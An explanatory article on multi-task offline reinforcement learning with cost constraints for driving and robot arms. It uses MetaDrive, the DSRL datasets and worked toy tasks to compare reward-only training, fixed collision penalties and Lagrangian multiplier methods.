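# Cost constraints in multi-task offline reinforcement learning for driving and robotic manipulation

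## What do reward, cost, task and offline data mean?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards for what it does. Researchers use it to train software that drives cars and moves robot arms. In multi-task offline reinforcement learning with cost constraints, one program learns several tasks from recordings instead of by trial and error, and in each task it has to keep a separate count of unsafe events under a limit. *CDCP* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) motivates the count with a car that should travel fast and smoothly without colliding, and a robot arm that should push, pick, grasp and place things efficiently without hitting nearby objects.

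### Agent, policy and return

The *agent* is the program that acts, and it works in short time steps. At each step it receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. The world then enters a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number.

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) presents a driving simulator in which the agent receives 240 readings of the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction, out to 50 metres. It also receives the car's steering, heading and speed, its distance from the edges of the road, and the relative positions of checkpoints along the route. (Strictly, this is an observation, a partial view of the state, but papers in this field often use the two words interchangeably.) The action sets the steering and the accelerator or brake. The reward at each step is the distance the car has moved along its lane, plus a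 small speed bonus that reaches 0.1 at 80 km/h. On the last step, the agent instead receives +10 for reaching the destination, or −5 for crashing or breaking a traffic rule, such as by leaving the drivable area.

A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and it may be random, assigning a probability to each action. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Training searches for a policy with a high return, so a car can learn to brake now so that it can reach its destination later.

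Many papers discount later rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ is between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues use γ = 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for a little over a third of its undiscounted value.

### Cost, cost limit and the constrained problem

Reward measures how well the task is going. *Cost* is a separate, non-negative signal that counts unsafe events such as collisions. The *cost limit*, which papers also call a budget or threshold, is the maximum expected cost a policy may incur per episode.

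The standard model that combines reward and cost is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo et al., 2024) defines it by the sets of possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, the reward function, the cost function, and the probabilities of the starting states. Without the cost function, it would be an ordinary Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

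Write τ for the record of one episode, R(τ) for the sum of its rewards, C(τ) for the sum of its costs, π for the policy and κ for the cost limit. The problem for one task is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[R(\tau)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[C(\tau)\big]\le \kappa .$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average total cost per episode is at most κ. 𝔼 stands for the average over episodes, which vary because the traffic varies and because the policy may be random.

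The formula limits the average cost, so a policy with a limit of 10 can have a cost of 40 in one episode and zero in the next three and still be within its limit. The formula compares policies within the limit only by their return, so a policy with an average cost of 9.9 ranks above a safer one with an average cost of zero and a slightly lower return.

Guan and colleagues' version of the problem allows several kinds of cost, each with its own limit, so a designer could cap collisions and speeding separately. It also discounts costs along with rewards. Discounting is convenient when an episode has no fixed end, but it is an odd way to measure safety because later collisions count for less. At γ = 0.99, a collision five hundred steps into the drive counts for less than a hundredth of a collision at the start. Liu and colleagues instead add up undiscounted costs over an episode of limited length,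 which is the most natural meaning of "cost per episode". A limit of 10 on the discounted cost is therefore a different requirement from a limit of 10 on the undiscounted total.

A *task* is one such problem, with its own states, reward and cost. Guan and colleagues note that tasks may differ in their reward functions, state spaces and how the world responds to actions. A *multi-task policy* is a single policy trained for several tasks, usually to maximise the average return across them.

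### Learning from records

An agent that learns by trial and error tries actions whose consequences it does not yet know, and early in training many of them are bad. This is harmless in a video game but not on a real road, where Liu and colleagues call such exploration unfeasible. Li and colleagues say public safety makes it difficult for researchers to train or test driving policies in the physical world on a large scale. The same problem arises with a robot arm that works next to glassware or people.

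In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns its policy from a fixed set of recorded episodes and does not act in the world during training. Each recorded step includes what the agent observed, what it did, the reward, what it observed next, and whether the episode ended. For safe learning, the record must also include the cost. DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), the collection of datasets that accompanies the paper by Liu and colleagues, therefore stores both a reward and a cost for every step.

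*MESA* (2021), a paper on adapting robots safely to new conditions, suggests taking records of unsafe events from the accident logs of earlier deployments, so that a learner can use them without repeating the accidents. Ordinary careful driving produces far fewer such records. Li and colleagues released a dataset of human driving in their simulator with a success rate of 97 per cent, which is good for imitation but contains few failed drives from which to learn what a crash looks like.

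Agents can instead train in a simulator, where crashes hurt no one, but their skills may not carry over to the real world. Li and colleagues trained agents on increasing numbers of artificial maps and tested them on 100 traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings of real roads, rebuilt inside the simulator. More artificial maps improved the agents' performance on new artificial maps, but not on the real scenes. Mixing real scenes into the training set did help. At least in that experiment, extra simulation could not replace recordings of the real world.

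Guan and colleagues write that offline learning ensures safety both during training and in use. Training is safe in the narrow sense that the computer learns from old records without moving a vehicle or robot. In use, however, the policy may choose an out-of-distribution action, one that the records do not contain in similar situations, so its value can only be guessed. Research practice is also less purely offline than the name suggests. Liu and colleagues tuned their algorithms' settings by running the resulting policies in the simulators, and they acknowledge that how best to tune without such runs remains an active research question.

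### MetaDrive and DSRL

MetaDrive builds its roads by joining blocks such as straights, curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections. It then adds traffic, which by default follows fixed driving rules and reacts to the agent's car. A density setting controls the amount of traffic. In a sample of ten maps on the *Environments* page of MetaDrive's documentation, a density of 0.1 gave 8 vehicles on average and 0.5 gave about 43. The simulator gives up realistic graphics for speed, and Li and colleagues report up to 300 simulated frames a second on an ordinary PC.

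Nine of DSRL's 38 tasks are driving tasks from MetaDrive, one for each combination of three levels of road difficulty (easy, medium, hard) and three levels of traffic (sparse, mean, dense). The other 29 come from two simulators of simple robots. The counts below are from Liu and colleagues, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes the costs in the robot simulators.

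| Simulator | Tasks | Agents | What adds cost | Recorded episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | 16 | Point, car | Entering hazard regions | 40,310 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, velocity | 5 | Five simulated walking, hopping or swimming bodies | Exceeding a speed threshold | 11,399 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | Ball, car, drone, four-legged "ant" | Leaving a safe region; in some tasks, excess speed | 14,498 |
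| MetaDrive | 9 | Car | Collision, leaving the road, over-speed | 9,000 |

Results on DSRL are directly relevant to driving and simple moving robots. None of its agents is a robot arm, so evidence about manipulation must come from other sources.

The records also come from simulation. For most tasks, Liu and colleagues trained policies under many different cost limits and recorded their behavior, good and bad. For MetaDrive, they varied how aggressively a rule-based driver handled the car. They then removed some of the episodes with similar return and cost so that the data would cover a wide range of both. Each driving task has 1,000 recorded episodes of at most 1,000 steps. The highest total cost of any episode is 85 on the easy and hard roads and 50 on the medium ones. In their driving experiments, they set cost limits of 10, 20 and 40 and report cost divided by the limit, so a policy is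 within its limit when this value is 1 or less.

A policy that stays within its limit has limited only the events counted in that total, so it matters which events those are. For DSRL's driving tasks, Liu and colleagues name collision, leaving the road, and over-speed. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the same three, but *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions only collisions and off-road driving for the same nine tasks.

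The shorter list probably comes from other versions of the simulator. Li and colleagues originally charged a cost of 1 for every time step of contact with a vehicle, an obstacle, a sidewalk or a building, and nothing for speed. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which uses MetaDrive outside DSRL, sets the cost to 1 if the car collides or leaves the road and to 0 otherwise. The default code in MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* also charges 1 for a crash or for leaving the road, never more than 1 per step, and nothing for speed. (The same page lists a cost of 1 for hitting a human, but the cost function printed there for the standard environment doesn't check for it.) These defaults don't establish which events have a cost in DSRL, because its installation instructions fetch MetaDrive from a separate repository. The account to follow is the one from DSRL's creators, who list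 three events.

However, they do not give the cost of each event, so a total is hard to translate into crashes. Suppose every unsafe step adds 1, as in the simulator's defaults. In the obstacle courses that Li and colleagues designed for safety research, a collision does not end the episode, so a car that scrapes along a barrier for ten steps adds 10, while a violent impact that lasts one step adds 1. If speeding counts at the same rate, ten steps of mild speeding also add 10.

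### Two small tasks

Two invented tasks are simple enough to work through by hand. In task A, a car is behind a slow lorry and can follow it or overtake. In task B, a robot arm has to reach an object behind a glass and can go around the glass or reach straight past it. Each episode consists of one choice, so the reward for that choice is also the return.

| Task | Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
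| A: car behind a lorry | Follow | 4 | 0 |
| A: car behind a lorry | Overtake | 10 | 1 |
| B: arm and glass | Detour | 4 | 0 |
| B: arm and glass | Direct reach | 6 | 1 |

Each unsafe step, such as passing too close to the lorry or the glass, has a cost of 1. This definition of danger is broader than the one in DSRL's driving tasks, where a close pass without contact incurs no cost unless the car is also speeding or off the road. Each task has its own limit of 0.3 on expected cost per episode, and a policy may choose between the two actions at random, with any probabilities.

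## Why does an agent that only maximises reward act unsafely?

An agent that only maximises reward ignores costs and limits. In the two small tasks, the car overtakes for a reward of 10 and the arm reaches straight past the glass for a reward of 6, because the safer action earns only 4 in each. The mean reward is 8, the highest possible, but the cost in each task is 1, more than three times the limit of 0.3.

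Letting the agent choose at random does not change this. If the car overtakes with probability *p*, its expected return is 4 + 6*p* and its expected cost is *p*. The return rises with *p*, so training pushes *p* to 1. If the arm reaches directly with probability *q*, its expected return is 4 + 2*q*, so training pushes *q* to 1 as well. Both returns keep rising after the cost reaches 0.3, so an agent that maximises return does not stop there.

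### Outcomes missing from the reward

Training ranks policies by expected return, so two policies with the same expected return tie even if one collides in every episode and the other never does. The agent is *indifferent* to collisions only in the sense that their number doesn't affect this ranking. The arm would still reach directly if the cost of doing so rose from 1 to 1,000, or if the reward fell from 6 to 4.01, because any gain in return outweighs any cost.

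In driving and manipulation, the faster action often earns more reward but is also riskier. The agent's indifference to danger therefore matters more, because maximising reward gives it an incentive to choose the riskier action.

In MetaDrive, for example, the discount factor of 0.99 per step favours fast driving. The undiscounted reward for distance is the same however fast the car covers the route. After discounting, a car that covers the route at a steady pace in 200 steps keeps about 43 per cent of that reward, and a car that takes 400 steps keeps about 25 per cent. The faster car therefore receives about three-quarters more distance reward. The bonus of 10 for arriving shrinks to about 1.3 after 200 steps and to about 0.2 after 400. Overtaking a slow lorry therefore increases the discounted reward, provided that the car does not crash.

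The agent loses 5 reward for a crash that ends the episode but nothing for passing too close or driving too fast, so it has no reason to avoid either unless it leads to a crash.

Robot arms often learn from a simpler reward. *SafeDojo* (2026) presents a training method for vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The paper defines the standard version of the problem with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. An arm that knocks over a glass but still completes the task therefore earns the same reward as one that goes around the glass. The paper's simulated tests place obstacles either near the target object or farther away, along the arm's path. In the second arrangement, the natural route to the target risks a collision.

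Some unsafe outcomes also reduce the reward. *SafeDojo* notes that a single collision can make the task fail, damage the robot or disrupt its surroundings. An agent rewarded only for completing the task can learn to avoid collisions that make it fail, but it has no reason to avoid one that dents the gripper and leaves the task complete. Its policy can therefore look safe in a test where every serious collision also ruins the task, and then collide freely when collisions don't prevent success.

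### Why recorded data does not solve the problem

Many offline methods discourage out-of-distribution actions, which protects against actions whose consequences nobody has recorded but not against dangerous actions that are common in the data. The recordings with the highest return may be dangerous ones.

The effect is easy to calculate for one widely used offline algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL). Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use it to train one policy for reward alone and another for low cost alone, as parts of a larger method. IQL imitates recorded actions, but it gives more weight to actions that did better than expected. For the reward-only policy, the weight of an action is exp(β*A*), where *A* is the action's *advantage*, the difference between its estimated return and the estimated value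 of the state. The number β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. In a task with a single choice, this gives

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\; f(a)\,e^{\beta A(a)},$$

where *f*(*a*) is the share of recordings that contain action *a*.

Suppose the records for task A come from careful drivers who overtook in only 5 of 100 episodes. Overtaking earns 6 more than following, so with β = 1 each recorded overtake counts e<sup>6</sup>, or about 403, times as much as each recorded decision to follow. The trained policy therefore overtakes about 95 per cent of the time. If the direct reach is equally rare in the records of task B, the smaller gain of 2 raises its probability from 5 to 28 per cent with β = 1, and to about 95 per cent with β = 3. Both policies choose only actions from the records but are much more dangerous than the people they learned from.

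Imitation without any preference for reward would avoid this amplification, but it would still copy whatever danger the records contain. Chemingui and colleagues' comparison includes such a policy, which simply copies the recorded actions.<br>

Chemingui and colleagues report that the imitator's cost, averaged over limits of 10, 20 and 40, exceeded the limit in five of the nine MetaDrive tasks. It was highest on hard roads with medium traffic, at 2.32 times the limit. Liu and colleagues deliberately included aggressive driving in their records, and an imitator trained on ordinary careful driving would probably be safer.

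A designer could also delete the dangerous recordings before training. *SafeDojo* does something similar when it starts by training its arm policies to imitate collision-free demonstrations. But someone has to identify the collisions first, and labelling a recording unsafe already provides a cost signal. Deletion also removes examples that could teach a learner what leads to a collision. *SafeDojo* trains its contact predictor on 750 recordings with collisions and 750 without for each group of four tasks.

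### Reward-only agents in MetaDrive

Guan and colleagues trained one policy to maximise reward alone on all nine MetaDrive tasks. They used MTDiff, an existing multi-task method built on a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a usable output remains. They trained it three times from different random starting points. The average reward across the tasks was high, but the average cost was far above what they consider acceptable for practical use.

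That run shows that a capable reward-only method can incur high costs, but it does not isolate the cause. Their second experiment comes closer to doing so. It tests their own method, CDCP, which generates a short sequence of actions from the recent states, a description of the task, a desired reward and a desired cost. The full method stayed within its cost limit. Removing the cost condition raised the reward and pushed the cost well past the limit. Removing either of two other components also pushed the cost over the limit, but only slightly.

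This is probably because a model given only a high reward target reproduces the driving that earned high reward in the recorded data, which also had a high cost. The curves for both experiments are averaged over the nine tasks, so they show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size on any one road.

Chemingui and colleagues report results for each task, although their agents learn one task at a time. They used IQL to train two agents on the same records. The reward-only agent ignored cost, and the cost-only agent ignored reward and tried to minimise total cost. The table shows the average return, cost and number of steps per episode.

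| Road and traffic | Reward-only: return | Cost | Steps | Cost-only: return | Cost | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, sparse | 409 | 69.4 | 745 | 115 | 3.2 | 782 |
| Easy, mean | 304 | 53.0 | 728 | 35 | 3.1 | 172 |
| Easy, dense | 257 | 41.8 | 751 | 98 | 0.8 | 794 |
| Medium, sparse | 247 | 35.1 | 575 | 167 | 16.5 | 515 |
| Medium, mean | 197 | 28.8 | 479 | 118 | 9.9 | 627 |
| Medium, dense | 196 | 32.9 | 352 | 96 | 1.8 | 594 |
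| Hard, sparse | 232 | 30.9 | 668 | 50 | 5.5 | 168 |
| Hard, mean | 208 | 25.7 | 605 | 83 | 4.7 | 373 |
| Hard, dense | 221 | 31.7 | 562 | 106 | 15.8 | 253 |

On average across the nine tasks, the reward-only agents earned about 2.6 times the return of the cost-only agents and incurred about 5.7 times the cost. With a cost limit of 20, every reward-only agent exceeded the limit and every cost-only agent stayed within it. With a limit of 40, six of the nine reward-only agents also stayed within it. Whether a reward-only agent counts as unsafe therefore depends partly on the limit the designer sets.

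Episode length complicates the comparison, because a car that stops early has less time to incur cost. In eight of the nine tasks, the cost-only agent also has the lower cost per step. On the hard road with dense traffic, however, the cost-only agent incurs about 6.2 per hundred steps and the reward-only agent about 5.6, so the cost-only agent's lower total there comes from shorter episodes.

The reward-only agent has both its highest cost and its highest return on easy roads with sparse traffic, even though these have the fewest cars to hit. Across all nine tasks, its cost is between 12 and 17 for every 100 points of return, so cost grows roughly in proportion to progress along the road. One explanation is speeding, which is easy on an open road. Speeding adds cost as crashes do, so a cost of 69 need not mean 69 crashes.

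In the same paper, Chemingui and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second algorithm, SAC+BC, which combines a general-purpose learning method with a term that keeps actions close to the recorded ones. Its reward-only agents had costs of only 1 to 4 in MetaDrive, within any of the usual limits, but they had hardly learned to drive. Their episodes lasted only 16 to 42 steps, and their returns ranged from about −4 to 10. A return near −4 with a cost of 1 would fit a car that leaves the road almost at once and takes the penalty of 5. The costs were low because the agents failed to maximise reward, so they are little evidence of how safely an agent acts when it succeeds.

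CarGoal1, a task in which a simulated car-like robot drives to one goal after another among hazard regions, allows a cleaner comparison because every episode lasts 1,000 steps. With IQL, the reward-only agent earned a reward of 13.7 at a cost of 26.1, and the cost-only agent earned 11.8 at a cost of 9.4. The reward-only agent incurred nearly three times the cost for about 16 per cent more reward. With SAC+BC, the reward-only agent earned only 2.2 at a cost of 89. Chemingui and colleagues describe such behaviour as a reckless pursuit of rewards, but when an agent earns less than a cautious one, the main problem is that it learned the task poorly. Training did not correct its unsafe behaviour because its objective ignored cost.

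They also found that the two policies affect each other when they share most of one network. With IQL, the shared reward policy had a lower cost than the separate reward-only agent in 23 of the 38 DSRL tasks. On the easy road with sparse traffic, its cost fell from 69.4 to 25.4, but its return fell from 409 to 119 and its episodes became much shorter. So training on cost elsewhere in the network can change a reward-maximising policy, but this doesn't guarantee safety and can greatly reduce performance.

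### Arms and hands trained for success

Robot arms and hands pose the same problem, and much of the field has trained them without accounting for safety separately. According to *VLSA* (2025), which adds a safety layer to vision-language-action models after training, safety is overlooked in most existing models of this kind. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *RBGA* that most earlier work on robotic hands imposes no explicit safety constraint, although unsafe contact can damage the hand or its surroundings.

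A reward for completing a task can miss unsafe behaviour. In the manipulation tasks, two simulated hands pass an object between them, and the safety constraint applies either to one joint or to several finger joints. The reward measures progress with the object, and a separate cost measures unsafe behaviour by the hand. Without the cost, the agent would receive no penalty for violating the joint constraint while delivering the object.

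*SafeDojo* measures both a *task success rate*, which counts every episode in which the arm completes the instruction, and a *safe success rate*, which counts only those it completes without a collision. An arm that completes eight tasks out of ten but collides in three of the eight has a task success rate of 80 per cent and a safe success rate of 50 per cent. The task success rate alone would not reveal these collisions, and training that rewards only success would reduce them only where they make the task fail.

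Some recent methods therefore treat safety separately from reward during training. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), SafeVLA maximises the task return while keeping each of several safety costs within its own limit. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports 57 per cent less cumulative safety cost than SafeVLA, averaged over five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, and a success rate 0.13 higher.

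Both of those methods account for safety during training, so the comparison cannot show how often an arm trained only for success collides. It does show that a better method can improve both success and safety, so the two need not always conflict. A clumsy policy may also collide without gaining anything. The conflict is unavoidable only when no available action is both the most rewarding and the safest, as in the two small tasks. For arms and hands, the case against training for success alone rests more on this reasoning and on how researchers define the tasks than on measurements like those from MetaDrive.

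### Would a complete reward already contain safety?

A defender of reward maximisation can accept all of this and argue that the reward is wrong. Someone who would rather wait behind the lorry than pass it too closely does not really value overtaking at 10 and following at 4, because those numbers measure only progress along the road. If the reward included everything that mattered, such as the danger to the lorry driver and the risk of breaking the glass, the policy with the highest return would also be the one the designer preferred. On this view, a separate cost is needed only when the reward is incomplete.

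The experiments do not refute this view, because they show that maximising an incomplete reward is dangerous, which its defenders already believe. In each experiment, the researchers counted something as a cost that the reward either left out or penalised too little to prevent.

The simplest way to include safety in the reward is to subtract a penalty, which *SafeDojo* writes as *r* − λ*c*, where *r* is the task reward, *c* is the safety cost and λ is a fixed number that sets how much reward each unit of cost cancels. The agent would still maximise a single number, but collisions would lower it. *SafeDojo* rejects this approach for its robot arm on the grounds that the result depends heavily on λ, and that a trajectory over the cost limit can still score higher than one within the limit if it earns enough reward.

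## Why not subtract a penalty for collisions from the reward?

The obvious reply to *SafeDojo* is to tune the penalty weight, *w*. The designer trains a policy with one value of *w*, counts its collisions in a simulator, then raises *w* if there are too many or lowers it if the car drives too cautiously. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work on urban driving in which researchers varied the collision penalty, measured the collision rate and the time to reach the goal, and picked a suitable compromise.

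Subtracting a penalty works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and needs no separate critic for cost. But the two small tasks show that there may be no value of *w* that produces the caution the designer wants, even though a large enough *w* removes the incentive to take any unsafe action.

### One weight for two tasks

In task A, overtaking is worth 10 − *w* after the penalty and following is worth 4, so the car overtakes whenever *w* is below 6. In task B, the direct reach is worth 6 − *w* and the detour 4, so the arm reaches directly whenever *w* is below 2.

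| Weight | Task A | Task B | Cost in A, B | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Overtake | Direct reach | 1, 1 | 8 |
| Between 2 and 6 | Overtake | Detour | 1, 0 | 7 |
| Above 6 | Follow | Detour | 0, 0 | 4 |
| None (best policy within both limits) | Overtake 30% of the time | Direct reach 30% of the time | 0.3, 0.3 | 5.2 |

With a weight between 2 and 6, the car always overtakes and exceeds its limit, while the arm never reaches directly, even though its limit allows it to do so 30 per cent of the time. With a weight above 6, both tasks are within their limits, but the agent takes no risky actions, even those the limits allow. The best policy within both limits earns 4 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8 in task A and 4 + 2 × 0.3 = 4.6 in task B. A shared weight penalises danger equally in both tasks, which suits a limit on their pooled cost better than a separate limit for each.

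Even if each task has its own weight, no weight makes 30 per cent the single best overtaking rate in task A. If the car overtakes with probability *p*, its expected penalised reward is 4 + 6*p* − *wp*. This is highest when the car always overtakes if *w* is below 6, and when it never overtakes if *w* is above 6. At *w* = 6 the reward is 4 for every *p*, so overtaking 30 per cent of the time ties with always overtaking.

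The penalty fails in the small tasks because of the shape of the trade-off between return and collisions. In task A, a limit of κ allows a return of 4 + 6κ for κ up to 1, which is a straight line with a slope of 6. If the line curved smoothly, maximising the penalised reward would find the point where the slope equals *w*, and tuning *w* could find the right point. On a straight stretch, a weight equal to the slope fits every point equally well, and any other weight leads to an end. The small tasks are an extreme case. A real driving task includes many situations, each with its own switching point, so its trade-off consists of many short straight stretches and a well-tuned weight can come close to the limit.

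Penalty weights have a further problem if designers want a car that does not choose its actions at random. Suppose the car in task A can also wait for a wide gap before overtaking, for a reward of 5 and an expected cost of 0.25. Waiting is then the best single action within the limit, but no weight gives it the highest score. Immediate overtaking scores higher than waiting at every weight below about 6.7, and following scores higher than waiting at every weight above 4.

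*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties across deep learning, proves a similar result for a continuous choice. The problem is to minimise cos *x* while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit, with *x* between 0 and π/2. The solution lies inside that range, but minimising cos *x* plus a weight times sin *x* gives either 0 or π/2, whatever the weight.

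Even where a good weight exists, finding it takes repeated training. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave an average of 54 per cent or less, and the six largest gave 75 per cent or more. Of the weights that met the requirement, the one that came closest to 70 per cent gave 74 per cent accuracy, against 84 per cent for a method that targeted the limit directly. The researchers concede that a finer search might well find a weight that works. In a second experiment, on limiting the size of a network, a systematic search for a weight took seven training runs.

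A penalty weight that works in one setting may not suit another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains agents to adapt to new tasks from their recent experience, tests eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000. In each environment, it picks the weight with the fewest violations among those that do not clearly reduce the return. That weight is 0.3 in the DarkRoom environment and 1 in PointGoal, a navigation task. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) notes that within driving, the best weights may change with the manoeuvre.

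Offline learning makes the search even harder, because the designer has to either estimate each policy's cost from the records or go back to running the policy.

### Adjusting the weight during training

A designer can instead state the limit and let the training algorithm find the weight. The standard tool is the *Lagrangian*, which combines the return and the cost limit in one expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)]-\kappa\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

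For a fixed λ, called the *multiplier*, maximising *L* is the same as maximising the penalised reward with *w* = λ, because λκ does not depend on the policy. The difference is that training also changes λ:

$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat{C}-\kappa)\big).$$

Here Ĉ is the measured or estimated cost of the current policy, and η is a step size. λ rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violation. In offline learning, Ĉ is a learned estimate, so its errors affect λ.

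The theory behind this seems at first to support penalties. For each λ, let *d*(λ) be the highest value of *L* that any policy reaches. This is never lower than the best return within the limit, because the second term is never negative for a policy within the limit. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that minimizes *d*(λ). In task A, *d*(λ) is 10 − 0.7λ up to λ = 6 and 4 + 0.3λ after that. Its lowest value is 5.8, at λ = 6, which equals the best return within the limit. In task B, the lowest value is 4.6, at λ = 2, which also equals the best return within the limit.

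*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the two numbers match if the rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). The result is surprising because return and cost are non-convex functions of the policy, and non-convex problems often have a gap.

Their proof replaces each policy with its *occupation measure*, which records how much discounted time the agent spends in each combination of state and action. Return and cost are weighted sums over this measure. Any mixture of two occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some policy, so if one policy earns 10 at a cost of 1 and another earns 4 at a cost of 0, some policy achieves each point on the line between them. The curve of best return against the cost limit therefore never dips below a straight line between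 two of its points, and a gap would require such a dip.

Neural networks cannot represent every policy exactly, but Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting error can be small. If the network's action probabilities differ from those of the intended policy by at most ε in every state, its occupation measure differs by at most ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε.

The theorem shows that two values are equal, but it doesn't ensure that maximising the penalised reward produces the policy the designer wants. In task A at λ = 6, a car that always overtakes has a return of 10 and loses 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 for exceeding the limit, so its Lagrangian is 5.8. A car that always follows has a return of 4 and gains 6 × 0.3 = 1.8, which also gives 5.8. The policy the designer wants has the same Lagrangian. Even with the perfect fixed penalty, an algorithm that maximises the penalised reward can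 therefore return the policy that always overtakes, whose average cost of 1 per episode exceeds the limit of 0.3.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) argue in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that such ties are common. Every problem without a constraint has a best policy that is deterministic, but problems with constraints often need a random one. When the best constrained policy is random, a deterministic policy must tie with it at the right multiplier.

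Their example is an agent that monitors two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each, and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. Choosing each available move with probability one half solves the problem. With fixed weights, the agent either returns to the middle as often as it can or stays in one region forever. The right policy maximises the weighted reward only when all three places are worth the same, and then every other policy does too.

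The zero-gap result can also fail when the model of the world is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows a transition probability only to within a range. If the policy has to meet its limit for every value in the range, the gap is zero only when the range contains a single value. Training a car in an imperfect simulator would involve similar uncertainty.

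Adjusting λ produces the right average, although it does not remove the tie. Suppose λ starts at 0 in task A, with a step size of 1, and the car uses the best policy for the current λ in each round. At first the car overtakes, which puts the cost 0.7 above the limit, so λ rises by 0.7 a round. After nine rounds λ is 6.3 and the car follows the lorry. The cost is now 0.3 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.3 a round until overtaking is the best policy again. From then on λ hovers around 6. Its rises of 0.7 balance its falls of 0.3 only if the car overtakes in three rounds out of ten, which is the correct share.

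In any one round, however, the car either always overtakes or never does, so when training stops, the final policy is either over its limit or needlessly cautious. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues discuss two remedies. The designer can average the policies from many rounds, but with neural networks this may mean storing all of them. Alternatively, the agent can learn a policy that takes λ as an input, and keep updating λ from its actual costs during use. They prove that the second remedy keeps long-run average costs within their limits and comes close to the best possible return, provided the cost measurements are unbiased. In a car, λ would respond to dangerous events only after they had happened.

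In practice, the policy takes time to respond to a new λ, which makes the swings wider. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, report that ordinary Lagrangian training oscillates and overshoots, so agents exceed their cost limits during training. Their remedy, taken from control engineering, is to make λ respond to the current excess cost and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated excess. The oscillation matters even in offline training, because the designer has to stop training at some point and deploy the resulting policy.

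The method also has its own settings, including the starting value and learning rate of λ. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a high starting value can keep the agent from completing its task, and a high learning rate causes excessive oscillation. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) finds that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to this learning rate, and shows the effect on MetaDrive and other tasks. It recommends a much lower learning rate for λ than for the policy.

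Learning the penalty weight during training still leaves the designer a number to tune, the step size of the weight's updates. A badly chosen step size solves the intended problem poorly, whereas a badly chosen fixed weight changes the problem being solved. In the classification experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, 15 of 20 step sizes reached the 70 per cent target, but none of the 20 fixed weights on the same grid did. Adjusting the weight during training added about 5 per cent to the training time. In reinforcement learning, *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports fewer violations with learned multipliers than with the fixed ones tested.

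### How much danger driving rewards accept

Researchers who choose collision penalties for driving by hand have mostly set them far too low. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving policies. They studied ten of the reward functions in detail, usually after writing to their designers. For nine of the ten, they could estimate a car's return from crashing halfway to its destination and from staying parked. Crashing earned the higher return under seven of the nine.

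MetaDrive's reward subtracts a penalty for collisions. A car that crashes after 150 metres earns about 150 for distance and loses 5 for the crash, while a parked car earns nothing.

A reward that ranks the crash below staying parked may still tolerate a great many crashes. To measure this tolerance, Knox and colleagues calculate an *indifference point*, the probability of success *p* at which setting out is worth exactly as much as staying parked. If *G* is the return of each kind of trip, then

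$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} .$$

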